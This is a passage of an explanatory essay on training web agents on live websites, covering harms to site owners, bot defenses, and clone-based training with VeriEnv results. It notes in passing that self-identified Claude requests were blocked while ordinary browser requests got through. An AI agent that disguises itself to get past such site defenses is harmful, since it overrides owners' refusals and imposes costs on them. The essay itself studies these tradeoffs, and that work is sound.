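| Abandoned carts and held stock | An agent reserves the last rental truck and leaves | Inferred from sample tasks |
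| Distorted analytics | Hundreds of visits end without an order | Inferred |
| Server load | Many agents open pages at once | Inferred from the size of the projects |

Load is probably a minor problem for most sites in a broad collection. If Explorer's failed runs were as long as its successful ones, the 175,000 runs included about 1.35 million actions, or roughly 27 for each of the 49,000 addresses. That would add very little load to an ordinary web server, though a single action can trigger many requests.

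Training can concentrate the traffic much more. About half of WebGym's tasks belong to just 20 websites. Bai and colleagues report that their system can collect 1,800 runs in half an hour, averaging 13.2 steps each. If training sampled all tasks equally, each of those 20 sites would receive about 90 runs an hour, or 20 actions a minute. A large shop's website could easily handle this traffic, but it might strain a small organization's server.

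A method like AutoSurfer's could be harder on a single live site. Its second pass alone could take 30,000 actions, with up to 1,000 longer tasks of up to 30 steps each, and exploration would add more. The number of actions matters less than their effects, since one false report to the police can waste more of someone's time than thousands of page views.

Agents' visits can distort a site's analytics and mislead its owner even when the server can handle the traffic. Suppose a small shop gets 200 visits and four orders a day, so 2% of visits lead to an order. If agents add 100 visits and never buy anything, the rate falls to 1.3%. An owner who has just redesigned the checkout page may blame the redesign and reverse a change that real customers liked. Facebook could exclude its testing bots from its statistics because it knew which users were bots, but a shop would first have to recognize agents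 that use an ordinary browser.

Other users can lose out too. Many ticket sites hold seats while a buyer fills in a form. An agent that stops at the payment page, as instructed, may keep a seat from other buyers until the hold expires. Stopping earlier would avoid this, but the agent would learn less about booking.

A developer can also underestimate the total effect by looking at each run separately. One false enquiry through a contact form is a small nuisance, but if ten companies collect data in the same way, the owner may receive ten and has to read each one to find out that it is false. Someone who makes a living from a few enquiries a week may waste an hour preparing a quote for a customer who does not exist.

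### How site owners object and respond

Site owners can object that they bear these burdens while the developer keeps the trained model. They also cannot tell in advance which runs are harmless. Many forbid automated access in their terms of use, but it is impractical for people to check the terms of every site in a large collection. At ten minutes per site, reading the terms of 49,000 sites would take more than 8,000 hours.

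Technical defenses do not depend on anyone reading the terms. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) reports several that came up in informal tests. Over two days in September 2026, Saxton used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to read pages but not operate them. Some sites named Claude's bots in robots.txt, a file sites use to ask automated visitors to stay away from some or all of their pages. CNN refused requests labeled as Claude's but sent a normal page to an ordinary request. Booking.com came back blank, and a direct request triggered a bot check.

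The CNN result shows that a defense is limited if it relies on visitors identifying themselves, because an agent in an ordinary browser may get through. Bot checks are stricter, but they also hinder some real visitors and agents working for the site's own customers. In Saxton's tests, Anthropic's own blocklist caused some of the refusals by stopping requests to Reddit and the BBC before they were sent.

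Blocking has already affected research. Pahuja and colleagues tested their models on 83 of 104 tasks on live websites because the others were not consistently accessible. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) later dropped 80 of 300 tasks because of similar problems in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*. If well-defended sites also turn away data collectors, more of the collectors' traffic will go to sites without such defenses, whose owners may be the least able to deal with it.

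Owners can reduce the harm without blocking every agent. They can require a confirmed email address before a form reaches staff, shorten the time a cart holds stock, and limit how often one visitor can submit anything. The Philadelphia site's spam filter worked similarly. These measures cost money and may drive away people with genuine enquiries, so the owner takes on part of the developer's costs.

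### The developers' case for live sites

Developers want agents that work on real websites. Bai and colleagues point out that these sites vary and keep changing. A shop may display different products on each visit, so the same clicks can lead to different results. An agent trained on a few fixed copies of websites might memorize where the buttons are.

The WebGym results support training on a wide range of sites. After training on WebGym, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate rose from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 test tasks, each on a different website that did not appear in the training tasks. An agent running on GPT-5-Thinking, a much larger model, reached 29.8%. The experiment did not include a model trained on equally varied copies of websites, so it doesn't show that the sites had to be live.

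Developers can also argue that users will send agents to these websites anyway. A poorly trained agent may make more mistakes there than a well-trained one, and some of those mistakes will create the same false orders and messages. This argument is strongest for training agents to find information, because practicing that on a live site usually changes little. It is weaker for forms and purchases, because every practice attempt risks the harm that the training is meant to prevent.

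A developer can limit live exploration to tasks that only read information, and can check outgoing requests for signs of a change to the site. The developer could also ask site owners for permission, identify the agent honestly and give a contact address. Owners could then report a problem before the agent repeated it on the next site, instead of waiting weeks for a review of the recordings.

### Recreated websites

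The main alternative is to build a copy of the website that agents can change freely. WebArena's hand-built sites already serve this purpose, but there are only a few of them. Chae and colleagues automated the work with a system called VeriEnv:

1. A coding agent running on GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of a real website.
2. It writes a working imitation, including the pages, the server code and a database.
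3. It operates the imitation in a browser, looks for faults and repairs them.
4. A language model writes practice tasks, each with a short program that checks the answer or the final state of the site.
5. Another agent attempts the tasks, and the developers train it on the runs that pass the check.

The screenshots came from Mind2Web, so the coding agent did not need to explore the original sites. Cloning one site took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, including debugging and writing the tasks. At that rate, all 149 sites would have cost about $540.

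Besides being safer, recreated sites let a program check an agent's work against the site's database, as in step 4. On a live site, an agent's developer cannot look in the database to see whether the agent booked the right room. Explorer therefore uses a language model to judge success from what the agent saw, and that model may accept a run that only appears to have worked. In one VeriEnv task, the program queries the clone's database for the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio, and checks the agent's answer against the result.

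Four graduate students in computer science tested samples of the clones. They found that 90% of functions worked correctly and rated the appearance 4.7 out of 5. Search was the least reliable function, at 81%, while navigation and forms always worked. The automatic checks were right only 76% of the time, mostly because resetting a database could fill it with different data.

The 149 sites include some unsuccessful clones. Chae and colleagues analyzed 136 sites and found that 39 had failed, often because the coding agent had left out the script that starts the server. They trained on 97 sites, the same number that had not failed in that analysis. The table shows how two small models performed before and after training.

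| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | WebArena-Lite | 7.88% | 13.94% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | WebArena-Lite | 3.03% | 12.73% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mind2Web-Online | 13.18% | 20.45% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Mind2Web-Online | 11.36% | 24.55% |

WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, so Qwen3-4B completed about ten more after training. Its success rate rose from 4.17% to 23.81% on the copy of Reddit but fell slightly on GitLab. Mind2Web-Online is the more relevant test here because it uses live websites. Both models improved on it, so at least some of what they had learned on clones carried over to real sites not used in training.

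Both models still failed at least three quarters of the tasks on live sites, and current large models would do much better. The study also did not repeat the training on the original websites, so it shows that agents can learn useful skills on clones, but not how much they lose by practicing there instead.

### What the copies lose

A coding agent working from screenshots has to invent everything they do not show. If it recreates the team's notes app from pictures of the main screen, it can draw the box with an arrow and make the note disappear when someone presses that button, but it cannot know whether the real button also notifies colleagues. The 90% figure does not measure this kind of match, because the raters tested whether functions worked on the clone, not whether they had the same consequences as on the original.

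Chae and colleagues also note that YouTube and arXiv, an online archive of research papers, are difficult to copy because they deliver large numbers of videos or documents. They suggest using a few sample files as placeholders. An agent can learn to press "Play" this way, but not how to deal with a video that is unavailable in its country.

The researchers disable outside network access while agents train, which prevents the agents from sending false enquiries to real people. Disabling access also removes confirmation emails, the delivery company's tracking page and any sign-in through another service. The part of the system that checks results does not cover payments, authentication or personal information. A clone may still have a login page, and 95% of the logins that raters tested worked, but an agent will not encounter a bank's fraud check.

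The clones also have no other users. On a real marketplace, another buyer may take the last item while the agent is comparing prices, or a seller may reply with a question. A developer could add simulated users, as Facebook did in its testing system, but would have to make them behave realistically. Because one coding agent built all the clones, they may also share design patterns that real websites do not share, such as placing the "Save" button in the same corner.

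These gaps matter less for learning general skills, such as filling in forms and recovering from errors, than for learning a particular application. The latter may still require a disposable account.

Clones could still supply training examples that careful live collection leaves out. AutoSurfer's filter removes account creation and changes, so its training data has no examples of either. On a clone, an agent can register many fake users without affecting a real site's statistics.

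Chae and colleagues warn that cloning a website may conflict with intellectual property rights or terms of service, and advise developers to copy only sites for which they have permission or to use their own templates. An owner who gives permission could also provide a test version with the real server rules and invented data, so the developer would not have to guess what happens after the agent presses "Send".
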